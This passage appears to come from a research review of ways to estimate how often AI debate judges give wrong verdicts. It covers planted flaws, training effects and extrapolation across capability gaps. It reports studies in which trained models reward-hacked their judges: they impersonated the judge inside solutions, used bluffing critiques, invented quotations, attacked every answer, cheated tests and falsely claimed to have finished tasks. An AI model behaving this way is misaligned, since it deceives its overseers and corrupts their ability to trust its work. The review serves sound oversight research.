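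His study also shows the importance of checking that known flaws are real. Six designs that he had first counted as buggy were equivalent to the correct versions and had failed only because of how the simulator worked. He removed these six, which had accounted for half of the apparent misses in his larger set of 120 designs.

Other planted flaws have been harder to find than natural ones. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and compared these with bugs that reviewers had already spotted during OpenAI's normal work. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch.

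However, that comparison included only natural bugs that reviewers had found at least once. Any test of planted flaws against natural ones in debate has the same limitation, because researchers can use only the natural flaws that somebody eventually found, and the undetected ones may be harder to find. Mahmud's real bugs were not selected this way, since a test program had exposed them, but research arguments have no such test program.

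The detection rate also depends on which flaws are planted. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) describes an AI system that checks the assumptions behind studies of climate policy. In a benchmark of 33 planted flaws, 22 were passages rewritten to contain inadequate evidence and 11 were passages with the evidence deleted. The system caught 86% to 91% of the rewritten passages but only 45% of the deletions, or about 75% of the flaws overall.

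A test that planted flaws only by rewriting passages would have measured a detection rate of nearly 90%. With 10% flagged and 5% false alarms, the formula would give a true rate of 5.9% using that detection rate, but 12.5% using the rate for deletions. Which figure is closer depends on how many real studies go wrong by leaving something out, which can't be determined from the benchmark. The system answered "unknown" for the six deletions it missed. Counting that answer as a warning would have raised its detection rate for deletions to 100%, but might also have raised the number of false alarms.

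Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting a separate detection rate for each type of flaw, as Zhou and colleagues did. Their system caught 127 of 134 incorrect queries but only four of seven errors caused by inconsistent data. All the AI models had queried the same inconsistent data, so they tended to agree with the wrong answer. A single average is also misleading if harder-to-catch flaws are more common in ordinary use than in the test. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), this mismatch distorts the Rogan-Gladen estimate when the detection rate comes from examples chosen for convenience.

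### Flaws that neither debater can find

Whoever plants a flaw usually knows where it is, but in an obfuscated argument neither debater knows where the flaw is. Researchers can reduce this difference by having a third person plant the flaw without telling either debater where it is. The opponent then has to search for it, and the defender can't deliberately steer the discussion away from it.

This still doesn't reproduce an obfuscated argument. People can only plant flaws they can think of, in steps they understand, and another expert can often spot such flaws. In the 2020 physics debates, the debaters started with a false conclusion and built a long argument for it without learning where it failed.

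In mathematics, the person who plants a flaw can sometimes know where it is when nobody else could find it. Someone who multiplies two very large primes could stage a debate about the product, like the one about RSA-2048, and would know which of the dishonest debater's claims was false, although neither debater would. Researchers could run many such debates and count how often the judge accepts the false conclusion. But it is hard to see what the equivalent of the two primes would be in an argument about melting ice.

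The Rogan-Gladen formula gives no warning when obfuscated arguments are present. Suppose 5% of the arguments in ordinary use contain ordinary flaws, which the judge catches 80% of the time. Another 5% are obfuscated, and the judge can't distinguish them from sound arguments, so it rejects 5% of them, the same as its false alarm rate. The judge's flagged share is:

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 5% = 8.75%

A researcher who measured an 80% detection rate with ordinary planted flaws would estimate the true rate at (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 5%. That is the share of ordinary flaws alone, so the estimate leaves out the obfuscated arguments. The researcher would expect the judge to accept 10 flawed arguments per 1,000, but it accepts about 58. The flagged share would still have been 8.75% if the obfuscated arguments had all been sound.

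### The average flaw and the worst one

Even a perfectly representative set of planted flaws gives only the average detection rate. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of flaw, and a judge catches 90% of flaws of the first nine kinds but only 10% of the tenth kind. The judge's average detection rate is 82%. A debater that learned to use only the tenth kind would get 90% of its flawed arguments past the judge, compared with 18% on average.

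Researchers can look for such weak points by searching for flaws the judge misses. McAleese and colleagues did a mild version of this. They gave the programmers who inserted bugs an AI critic and asked them to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. They didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably harder to spot, for the critic and for the researchers themselves.

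Keeping only the bugs that the critic missed at least once in three tries would lower its detection rate even if the programmers didn't write harder bugs. Suppose the critic catches half of the bugs 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, for an average of 70%. The rule would keep about 27% of the easier bugs and 87.5% of the harder ones. On new attempts, the critic would catch the remaining bugs about 59% of the time.

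Liu and colleagues filtered their debates too. They had six AI models judge each manipulated debate and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. Their 8.6 points therefore come from debates that had already swayed at least one model, and unfiltered manipulations might have had less effect.

This filter doesn't find the worst case either. Suppose a manipulation has no real effect, and each AI judge has a 5% chance of switching towards the manipulated side and the same chance of switching away from it. About one debate in five would pass the filter by luck. Failed debates were regenerated, so an ineffective manipulation would eventually get through. The human result lies between the effects of typical manipulations and those of the strongest ones.

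Researchers searching for a judge's weak points also have to avoid mistaking bad luck for a weakness. Suppose they test 20 kinds of flaw on 25 arguments each, and the judge's true detection rate is 80% for every kind. The lowest rate they see will typically be about 65%, just by chance, so they should test the apparent weak point again on new arguments. Similarly, Mahmud doesn't treat results on his 22 hardest designs as unbiased estimates for the 12 models he tested, because he picked designs that at least half of those models got wrong.

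Developers could put both rates into the Rogan-Gladen formula. With 10% flagged and a 5% false alarm rate, an average detection rate of 80% gives a true rate of 6.7%, and a lowest detection rate of 40% gives 14.3%. The higher figure is an upper limit only if no kind of flaw in ordinary use is harder to catch than the hardest one found in the search. A longer search might find a kind that the judge catches 20% of the time, which would raise the limit to 33.3%. If the search finds flawed arguments that the judge rejects no more often than sound ones, the formula gives no upper limit.

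## How training the debaters changes the error rate

Nearly all the error rates so far come from debaters that were not trained to win. Elasky and colleagues did not study the effects of training. Liu and colleagues told their models which manipulations to use, so they did not test whether models would learn them through training. Developers who reward AI systems according to debate verdicts need the error rate for the trained systems, which may argue quite differently than they did before training.

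Training can lower the error rate by making the proposer right more often. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of false answers and rejects 5% of true ones. If 65% of the proposer's answers are true, the error rate is 13.75%. If training raises that share to 75%, the error rate falls to 11.25%, although the judge is no better at spotting false answers. But training can also make the false answers more convincing. If the judge then accepts 60% of them, the error rate rises to 18.75%, even with 75% of the answers true. The error rate measured before training doesn't show whether training will raise or lower it.

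An AI system is reward hacking when it raises its reward by exploiting mistakes in the scoring, without doing the task better. In debate, this means a debater learns to get the judge to make predictable mistakes.

Early evidence on training was encouraging. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about a story against copies of themselves. The judge could see the story only through the debaters' quotations. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, debate was the only form of oversight in that study with a significant gain of this kind. But the judge's main handicap was not having the full story, and a judge that has all the material but can't follow the argument may be misled in other ways.

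### A judge that stayed the same

In a study Google DeepMind published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained a model without changing its judge. Any change in the judge's accuracy therefore came from what the judge was reading.

The experiments used maths problems similar to those in a US competition for strong school students, half for training and half for testing. Every problem had a reference answer, but the main experiments used these answers only for scoring. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model that could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The model being trained was from the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash class. It started slightly below the judge's level and soon surpassed it.

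Kenton and colleagues compared three ways of rewarding the model:

- **Consultancy:** The model wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The reward was the share of votes in favour.
- **Debate:** The same model also played a critic, who wrote a short critique before the judge voted. The critic's reward was the share of votes against the solution.
- **True answers:** The model got a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it didn't. This showed roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

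They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), a score that is 1 when every verdict is right, 0 when verdicts are no better than chance and −1 when every verdict is wrong. Unlike the error rate, the MCC gives no credit for accepting everything when most answers happen to be right. Suppose 750 of 1,000 answers are right. A judge that accepts them all has an error rate of 25%. So does a judge that rejects 150 of the 250 wrong answers but also 150 of the right ones. The judge that accepts everything has an MCC of 0 by convention. For the more discerning judge, it is:

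(600 × 150 − 100 × 150) / √(700 × 750 × 250 × 300) = 0.38

The numerator is the product of the counts of the two kinds of correct verdict, minus the product of the counts of the two kinds of error. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC during training as reward hacking.

In consultancy, the judge's MCC fell steadily while the model's reward rose, and the model's accuracy peaked and then declined. The model had learned to insert comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60% almost all did. The model also used authoritative language and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

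An error rate measured on the first day of training would have been accurate for that day's solutions, but a few weeks later the same judge, with the same instructions, would have been reading solutions written to fool it.

### What the critic changed

With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the model's accuracy did not decline after its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for consultancy and 77.3% for training on true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between consultancy and training on true answers.

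Comparing the peaks understates debate's advantage, because developers without an answer key could easily train a consultancy run well past its best point.

The evidence comes from only three runs of consultancy, four of debate and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the learning rate and used only half of each batch to improve solutions. This slower training might partly explain why the judge stayed stable for longer.

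Debate also worked only after the researchers stopped the critic from winning by writing more. In the main experiments, they penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. They think a model trained on debate will probably learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses unless its developers add limits like these. But 100 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, so a length penalty that prevents some wrong verdicts could cause others.

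The critic's behaviour also changed during training. It had instructions to confirm correct solutions and to criticise only errors that mattered. Early on it often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Some of its late objections were to steps the solution had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether the numbers had to be real.

Training the critic affects how developers can look for undetected failures. In Elasky and colleagues' debates, untrained critics endorsed some wrong answers, so the record contained no objection to them. A trained critic would do this less often, but its objections would be weaker evidence of an error because it objects to almost everything. An audit that sends contested verdicts to experts would therefore send them nearly every verdict.

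Kenton and colleagues also trained critics using the true answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so fairly well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were too noisy to learn from. Some verdict errors may therefore persist even when the critic knows that the solution is wrong.

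A repeat of the comparison used a weaker judge, which had to answer in fewer than 50 words without reasoning first. Consultancy broke down faster. Debate with a single critique did better than consultancy but was much less stable than with the normal judge. The critic relied on bluffing, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply made up for much of the judge's weakness, bringing the model's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge, where a reply had made no difference.

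Researchers sometimes test oversight by instructing a model to deceive, but training can change whether the model follows that instruction. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, it did so at first, but then learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems because that was an easier way to win. A critic told to mislead the weak judge kept inventing errors throughout training because the judge kept believing it. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since they did not try models that had learned to deceive during earlier training.

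### Critics that attacked everything

In *Research update*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment and saw more reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to propose and criticise solutions to competition maths problems. The judge was either the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B or a copy of the model they were training.

With the weak judge, both forms of debate produced more accurate proposers than consultancy did, but less accurate ones than training on true answers. In the longer form, where the critic spoke twice, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

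The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In the longer debates, it first agreed that the solution looked correct and then attacked it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always rewarded the critic for a rejection and gave it the last word.

The stronger judge classified solutions nearly perfectly when training began. It too rejected more correct solutions as training continued, though more gradually. Measuring its error rate only at the start would have missed this increase.

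The proposer's accuracy kept rising even as the verdicts got worse. Training compared eight attempts at each problem with one another, so a correct solution only had to score better than the wrong ones. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. If 90% of solutions are correct, the judge's error rate is 72.5%, but correct solutions still earn four times as much reward on average. This fits the model by Rad and colleagues, since the error rates on correct solutions (80%) and wrong ones (5%) add up to less than 100%.

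Developers who train a model on debate and then use only its answers might accept a high rate of unnoticed wrong verdicts, but someone who uses the verdicts to decide which research results to trust could not. Researchers who publish an error rate should therefore say whether it covers the verdicts, the trained model's answers or both.

Wells and colleagues present their results as an illustration. Their published plots come from a single random seed, and they worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy. Kenton and colleagues add that the model Wells and colleagues used already solved most of the problems before training, which left less room for improvement than in their own experiment. Both teams still found that unrestricted critics learned to exploit the judge.

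### Choosing the best of many arguments

Researchers can look for such effects without a training run. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a model write 50 solutions to each problem and a weaker judge score them. They then simulated drawing *n* solutions at random and keeping the one with the highest score. A larger *n* selects more strongly for high judge scores.

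With ten draws from 50 solutions, the chance of ending up with one of the five that the judge rates highest is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 65%. If those five are all wrong, accuracy can't exceed 35%, even if most of the 50 solutions are right.

To simulate debate, they also had the model write 50 critiques of each solution. They could then select critiques that lowered the judge's score, and vary the selection pressure on the critic and the proposer separately.

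One study tested 28 programming problems, puzzles and formal proofs, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both debaters. Choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles but lowered it on the programming problems. Adding a critique reduced the harm on programming problems and proofs. Letting the proposer reply improved accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on proofs.

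Selecting stronger critiques made almost no overall difference, which suggests that an untrained critic might be good enough. Early experiments led Kenton and colleagues to the opposite conclusion, because debate with a frozen critic did no better than consultancy. The two results may be compatible, since Gould and colleagues suggest that they didn't push the proposer hard enough to get past an ordinary critic.

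Selecting from 50 solutions can reveal only behaviour that the original model already shows occasionally, but training can gradually build up behaviour that the model would almost never have shown at first. Training can also reward a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, whereas Gould and colleagues chose the best solution to each question separately. An error rate that rises under selection suggests that training might raise it too, but one that stays low is much weaker evidence that training is safe.

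### Adding more judges

Voudouris (2026) argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots, which is the concern behind Irving's induced distribution. As a partial remedy, Voudouris proposes replacing the judge with a jury. Juries help when jurors make mostly unrelated mistakes, but when jurors share a bias, voting can increase the error rate.

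If each juror is wrong on 20% of ordinary questions, independently of the others, a majority vote of nine jurors is wrong on only 2% of them. But on a few questions, a shared bias might make each juror wrong 60% of the time, and the majority would then be wrong on 73% of those.

If untrained debaters almost never reach the biased questions, the jury's measured error rate will be about 2%. If trained debaters bring 30% of debates to those questions, the jury's error rate will rise to 23%, and a single juror's will rise from 20% to 32%. The jury still does better than one juror, but the measurement taken before training understates its later error rate by a factor of more than ten.

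AI jurors may share many of their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) reports on ten panels of three small language models that judged whether answers were correct. The best panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single model, because the strongest models mostly made the same mistakes. Choosing models that make different mistakes might help, but that requires knowing which questions each model gets wrong, and nobody knows this without true answers to check against.

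### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval leaves behind the errors reviewers tend to miss. Their argument applies beyond debate. The effect could grow stronger as training continues to select for errors that are hard to spot.

Suppose a system makes 250 errors in 1,000 research reports, 200 of them obvious and 50 subtle. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, for a total of 185, so their detection rate is 74%. Training then removes 180 of the obvious errors. Reviewers now catch 18 of the 20 remaining obvious errors and five of the 50 subtle ones, for a total of 23. Dividing 23 by the old detection rate of 74% gives an estimate of about 31 errors, but there are actually 70.

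In this example, the reviewers are less reliable than they seem, but they miss fewer errors after training, 47 instead of 65. Developers would be overconfident but still better off. The outcome is worse if training turns obvious errors into subtle ones instead of removing them. If that happened to 40 of the 180 obvious errors, the reviewers would miss 83.

In Kenton and colleagues' consultancy run, accuracy fell while reward rose, which suggests that training made the consultant better at defending wrong answers. They cite earlier work by Wen and colleagues showing that training on human feedback can encourage convincing but false answers. In Kenton and colleagues' debate runs, accuracy held steady, so the critic seems to have prevented much of this, at least for maths.

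Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect more trouble in safety research than in maths. AI systems may make mistakes unlike any that people make, use arguments that people can't follow, or produce so many reports that reviewers rush. This is an argument about future systems, not a measurement. One test they suggest is to tell an AI system to hide errors in a set of research papers and see whether reviewers with AI help can find them. Errors that a system hides on instruction might differ from those that training selects.

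### Maths problems as a gauge

The consultancy runs showed that rising reward doesn't indicate accuracy. Other signs can be measured without knowing the true answers, but they are hard to interpret. For example, the judge's assessments shrank in consultancy, which looked like a warning, but with the weaker judge they also shrank in debate, where accuracy held up better.

Kenton and colleagues also had each version of the proposer debate slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. Win rates stopped changing consistently after about 40% of training, around the time that accuracy levelled off. Comparing versions this way can show when the debaters have mostly stopped learning to beat each other, but not whether they were learning to be right or to be persuasive.

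Wells and colleagues mention a more direct check, which is to occasionally test the judge on questions with known answers. A developer training a model on safety research could include some maths problems, let the judge reward the answers as usual, and then compare its verdicts with an answer key. If the judge's accuracy on these problems starts to fall, the developer can stop training or go back to an earlier version.

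If accuracy is about 75%, a developer needs a test set of around 3,600 problems for each version of a model to measure the change between two versions to within two percentage points, which is about the size of debate's advantage at the peak. Testing both versions on the same problems would reduce that number.

An estimate of the error rate also has to account for tricks the model learns on other kinds of questions. Kenton and colleagues have some evidence that tricks spread easily. When they trained on only a fifth of the problems, the model's reward from the judge carried over to new problems much better than its reward for true answers did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. A model that learned to impersonate the judge in safety reports would probably do it in maths problems too. But all their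 problems were mathematical, and some tricks only work in one subject. For example, choosing a misleading comparison group would help a model win a debate about an experiment but wouldn't show up in algebra.

Reward hacking could also come sooner on safety research than on maths. It came sooner with the weaker judge, and a judge that follows maths better than safety research is in effect a weaker judge of safety research. Its verdicts on safety research could therefore go wrong while its verdicts on maths still looked fine. Training on fewer problems also sped up the whole process, and a developer may have far fewer good research questions than maths problems.

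The reward on the gauge questions must come from the judge, as it does on other questions. If developers used the answer key to reward the model on maths, it could learn to be accurate on maths while still learning to persuade the judge on everything else. The model must also not treat the gauge questions as a test, which is harder to ensure when they are the only maths problems among research tasks.

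Bowkis and colleagues analyse a similar problem, in which developers train a system on an easy-to-check task and hope that it will do well on a hard one. Good performance on the easy task has to indicate good performance on the hard one, and both the performance and this link have to survive the move from training to real use. Nobody can measure the link directly without a way to evaluate the hard task. Developers could instead try to understand how AI systems generalise well enough to predict the link, or find a better way to check the hard task. Bowkis and colleagues consider debate as one way to do that check, but using it to validate the link would require knowing debate's error rate on the hard task.

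## Extrapolation from easier questions and smaller capability gaps

Developers who can't check the answers to their hardest questions can estimate debate's error rate on them by extrapolation. They run debates on questions with known answers, at several levels of difficulty or with several sizes of capability gap (the difference in ability between the debaters and the judge). They then fit a curve to the error rates and extend it to the level where they can't check the answers.

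Extrapolation needs a weaker representativeness assumption than a single test set does. The checkable questions can have a different error rate from the others, as long as both lie on the same curve.

### Difficulty and gap can move separately

Researchers can make questions harder while keeping the same models, or change the models while keeping the same questions. If they change both at once, they can't tell which change caused the errors. For example, if a strong judge erred on 3% of school maths questions and a weak judge erred on 20% of research maths questions, those rates wouldn't help predict the strong judge's error rate on research maths. Elasky and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. Their puzzles were much harder than their programs, so they could not cleanly separate the critic's advantage over the judge from broader differences in ability.

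Measuring the capability gap is also difficult. Carro and colleagues compared models by their scores on general benchmarks, which cover many abilities, including persuasion. They report that the gap to Claude Opus 4.5 was largest for people and small open models. Yet debate made people more accurate and the small model Gemma less accurate, so no curve based only on the size of the gap could fit both results.

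Difficulty has a similar problem, because what is hard for people may not be hard for models. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, estimated difficulty from the past answers of thousands of language models to six sets of test questions. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance of a right answer depends only on the model's ability θ minus the question's difficulty β:

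chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>)

These estimates were only loosely related to human measures of difficulty such as school grade. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length on one set of maths problems. On the same set, the correlation with the number of reasoning steps was −0.08. A curve plotted from primary school to university questions may therefore not go from easy to hard for an AI judge.

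### Ratings for four oversight games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, fitted curves of this kind for debate and three other games in which one AI model oversees another. They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Elo is the rating system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and the opponent's is *H*, then:

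chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*H* − *G*)/400</sup>)

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance, and an overseer rated 400 points higher wins about 91% of the time.

Engels and colleagues then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models answered better. They expected ratings to be flat among models too weak to play the game at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and flatten again once models play as well as anyone can. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game. For the oversight games, they chose between a straight line and versions with one or two flat ends, using a statistical criterion that penalises each extra parameter.

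| Game | What the overseer does | How ratings changed with general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden Mafia member | Both sides rose, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side | The judge rose, the debaters stayed flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots code with a hidden malfunction | Both rose, the opponent much faster | 10.0% |
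| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI system from escaping in a role-play | The monitor rose, the opponent stayed mostly flat | 9.4% |

Two debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds before a judge who couldn't see the source text. Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four sets. The pattern in the table held on three of the sets, and on the fourth, neither side's rating changed much. Their 13 models produced many pairings of debaters and judge, but every pairing used the same questions. If a judge was right on 14 of 20, the margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way.

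The flat line for debaters is encouraging, since it means stronger debaters didn't cause more wrong verdicts. Engels and colleagues expected this because debate is adversarial, so added skill helps the honest debater as well as the dishonest one.

It also means that the error rate depends on more than the size of the gap. Suppose a judge has an error rate of 20%, and its rating in the game rises one point for every point of general ability, while the debaters' rating doesn't change with their general ability. Widening the gap by 200 points would leave the error rate at 20% if the debaters got stronger, but raise it to 44% if the judge got weaker. Researchers often use a weak judge to imitate a large gap because they don't have a superhuman debater. Under this fit, doing so would make debate look worse than it is.

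The success rates at 400 points are for nested oversight, not single verdicts. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. Engels and colleagues calculated the chance that every step succeeds, using the number of steps that made this chance highest. A rate of 51.7% could come from one verdict that is right 51.7% of the time or from two that are each right 72% of the time. Debate also has an advantage in the comparison because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random players almost never win the other games.

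The figures are also extrapolations. The models' general scores ran from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. To estimate results at a 400-point gap, Engels and colleagues assumed that the fitted lines continue without levelling off.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan for automating safety research that also relies on small steps, in which each generation of AI systems produces evidence that the next is safe. Small gaps reduce the need to extrapolate, but errors accumulate across the steps. If each of eight steps succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds 66% of the time.

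### Later tests of the gap

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) supports Engels and colleagues' finding that the judge's own ability matters, but is less reassuring about stronger debaters. It tried to separate the effect of a judge's ability from that of the capability gap between the judge and the model it grades, by comparing pairs with different models but the same gap. The models trained against AI judges that had no reference answers, and the study measured how many wrong answers the judges accepted. Within one family of models, weaker judges were fooled sooner, as they were in Kenton and colleagues' experiments. Making the trained model larger had mixed effects. Simple arithmetic slips by the judge don't seem to explain the pattern, since they appeared in 10, 12 and 9 of the 40 errors examined for each of three judges, with no increase for the weaker ones.

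*FormalJudge* (2026) found a clearer effect of the stronger side. Language models tried to detect deception by other models, and their accuracy dropped substantially as the deceiver got larger. Smaller judges did worse than larger ones. Nobody argued against the deceiver in either of these studies, so they don't contradict the flat line for debaters, but they suggest that its flatness depends on having an opponent who can answer.

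The best protocol can also change with the capability gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two AI systems work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. With the same pair of systems throughout, the collaborative format beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judge, but lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger judges. A developer who extrapolated from the stronger judges would have chosen the worse protocol for the weakest one.

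### From easy questions to hard ones

A related question is whether a skill learned on easy questions carries over to hard ones. This matters for debate because developers can train debaters and judges on easy questions that have an answer key, then use them on questions that don't.

Early results were promising. In *Generalization Analogies* (2023), a model that had trained on easy visual puzzles judged much harder ones with 75% accuracy. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) went a step further by training an evaluator on easy maths problems and using it to supervise another model on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model could get from easy data:

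share recovered = (score after easy training − score without training) / (score after hard training − score without training)

All three scores are on the hard test questions. The share was usually between 70% and 100%, though Hase and colleagues warned that it might fall if the difference in difficulty was large enough. The measure also doesn't show how good the final model is. If a model scores 40% without training, 56% after easy training and 60% after hard training, easy training has recovered 80% of the benefit of hard training, but the model still gets 44% of the hard questions wrong.

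Kordi and colleagues found much weaker transfer. They split each of their six question sets into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank with distance. At the most distant levels, some models did worse than they had without training. Kordi and colleagues think earlier work may have overestimated transfer because it used only two or three levels and relied on human ratings of difficulty, which can put questions that models find easy in the hard group.

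Reinforcement learning results from 2026 are mixed on whether training on easy tasks improves performance on hard ones. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that training on easy tasks raised one model's score on hard online-shopping tasks by 60.1 points, although hard training tasks generally helped more. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports gains of 3.5% to 12.1% on three small models with only a 10% share of easy labelled data. In *POPE* (2026), by contrast, mixing easy problems into training sped up progress on hard ones at first, but the model then plateaued below the level it reached when trained on hard problems alone.

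*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) may reconcile these findings. Models trained on a mixture of simple and moderately complex examples could solve problems more complex than any they had seen, but models trained on only very simple examples could not. For debate, this supports extrapolating slightly beyond a wide range of checked difficulty levels more than it supports extrapolating far from easy questions. All of these studies measured how often a model found the right answer, and a judge's ability to resist misleading arguments may transfer differently to harder questions.

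### Three curves through the same points

Even if transfer were not in doubt, the estimate can depend mostly on which curve researchers fit. For example, they might measure error rates of 2%, 4% and 8% at capability gaps of 100, 200 and 300 rating points, and want to know the rate at 600.

One option is to fit a straight line to the log-odds of an error, which are the logarithm of the error rate divided by the rate of correct verdicts. An error rate of 8%, for example, gives ln(0.08/0.92) = −2.44. The log-odds for the three measurements are −3.89, −3.18 and −2.44, which lie almost exactly on a line that rises by 0.72 per 100 points. At 600 points, the line reaches −0.27, which is an error rate of 43%. This choice has some theoretical support from Engels and colleagues' formula, in which the log-odds of an error rise in a straight line with the debaters' rating minus the judge's.

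Alternatively, the researchers might notice that the rate has doubled every 100 points and assume it will keep doubling, which gives 64%. Or they might reason that a judge choosing between two answers can't do much worse than guessing, and fit an S-shaped curve that levels off at 50%, which gives 32%.

| Gap in rating points | Measured | Levels off at 50% | Straight line in log-odds | Continued doubling |
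|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 200 | 4% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 300 | 8% | 7.9% | 8.0% | 8% |
| 400 | | 14% | 15% | 16% |
| 500 | | 23% | 27% | 32% |
| 600 | | 32% | 43% | 64% |

The three curves differ by at most 0.1 percentage points where there are measurements and by 32 at a gap of 600. The doubling curve must fail by 700, where it gives an error rate of 128%, but that doesn't show that it fails by 600. Distinguishing it from the log-odds line would take several thousand debates at a gap of 400, where the two differ by less than a percentage point, but only a few hundred at 500.

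Even if a straight line in log-odds is the right kind of curve, sampling error with 1,000 debates at each of the three gaps means the line could give anything from about 25% to 65% at a gap of 600. More debates would narrow this range, but they would help to choose between the curves only if some were at larger gaps.

### Failures that start above a threshold

Extrapolating with any of the three curves assumes that errors at a gap of 600 have the same causes as errors at a gap of 300. Obfuscated arguments may break this assumption, because less able debaters may be unable to build them. Debates at small gaps would then contain no examples of the problem.

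Suppose ordinary oversights cause errors in 2% of debates at every capability gap. Tests at gaps of 100, 200 and 300 would show a constant error rate, and any reasonable curve fitted to them would predict about 2% at 600. But if debaters learn to build obfuscated arguments once the gap reaches 450, and win 30% of all debates with them, the error rate at 600 would be about 31%, even though the measurements at smaller gaps were accurate.

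Engels and colleagues' three-stage curve includes such a threshold, since a rating stays flat until a model is able enough to play. If every tested model is below the threshold, the measurements cover only the flat part. Their criterion for choosing a curve would then select a flat line, because it penalises extra parameters and no measurement would support a bend. The flat line for debaters could therefore mean that debating skill doesn't help dishonest debaters, or that none of the models, the strongest of which was a version of GPT-4o, had enough skill for it to matter.

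Error rates can also change sharply once questions pass a certain difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. A model that can solve a task has less need to do either. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) similarly places the main danger where the trained model is near the limit of its ability and often wrong, and concludes that a larger judge doesn't remove it. That study tested a judge without an opposing debater. Even so, error rates on questions that debaters can answer may be a poor guide to error rates on questions they can't.

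### Checking the curve before relying on it

Extrapolation would be reasonable if the same mechanism caused the errors at every level, the trend were smooth, and the curve correctly predicted error rates at levels left out of the fit. Developers can test each condition to some extent.

To check the mechanism, experts can sort the errors at each gap by cause. Suppose the 20, 40 and 80 errors per 1,000 debates include 0, 2 and 16 in which nobody could find the flaw in the winning argument. These errors grew eightfold in the last step, while the others went from 20 to 38 to 64. If both trends continue, the gap of 400 would produce about 128 errors with no locatable flaw and roughly 100 others, a rate of about 23%, compared with 14% to 16% from the curves fitted to the totals. Two errors are too few for a reliable growth rate, but the 16 would still be a clear warning. Sorting works only for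 causes that have begun to appear.

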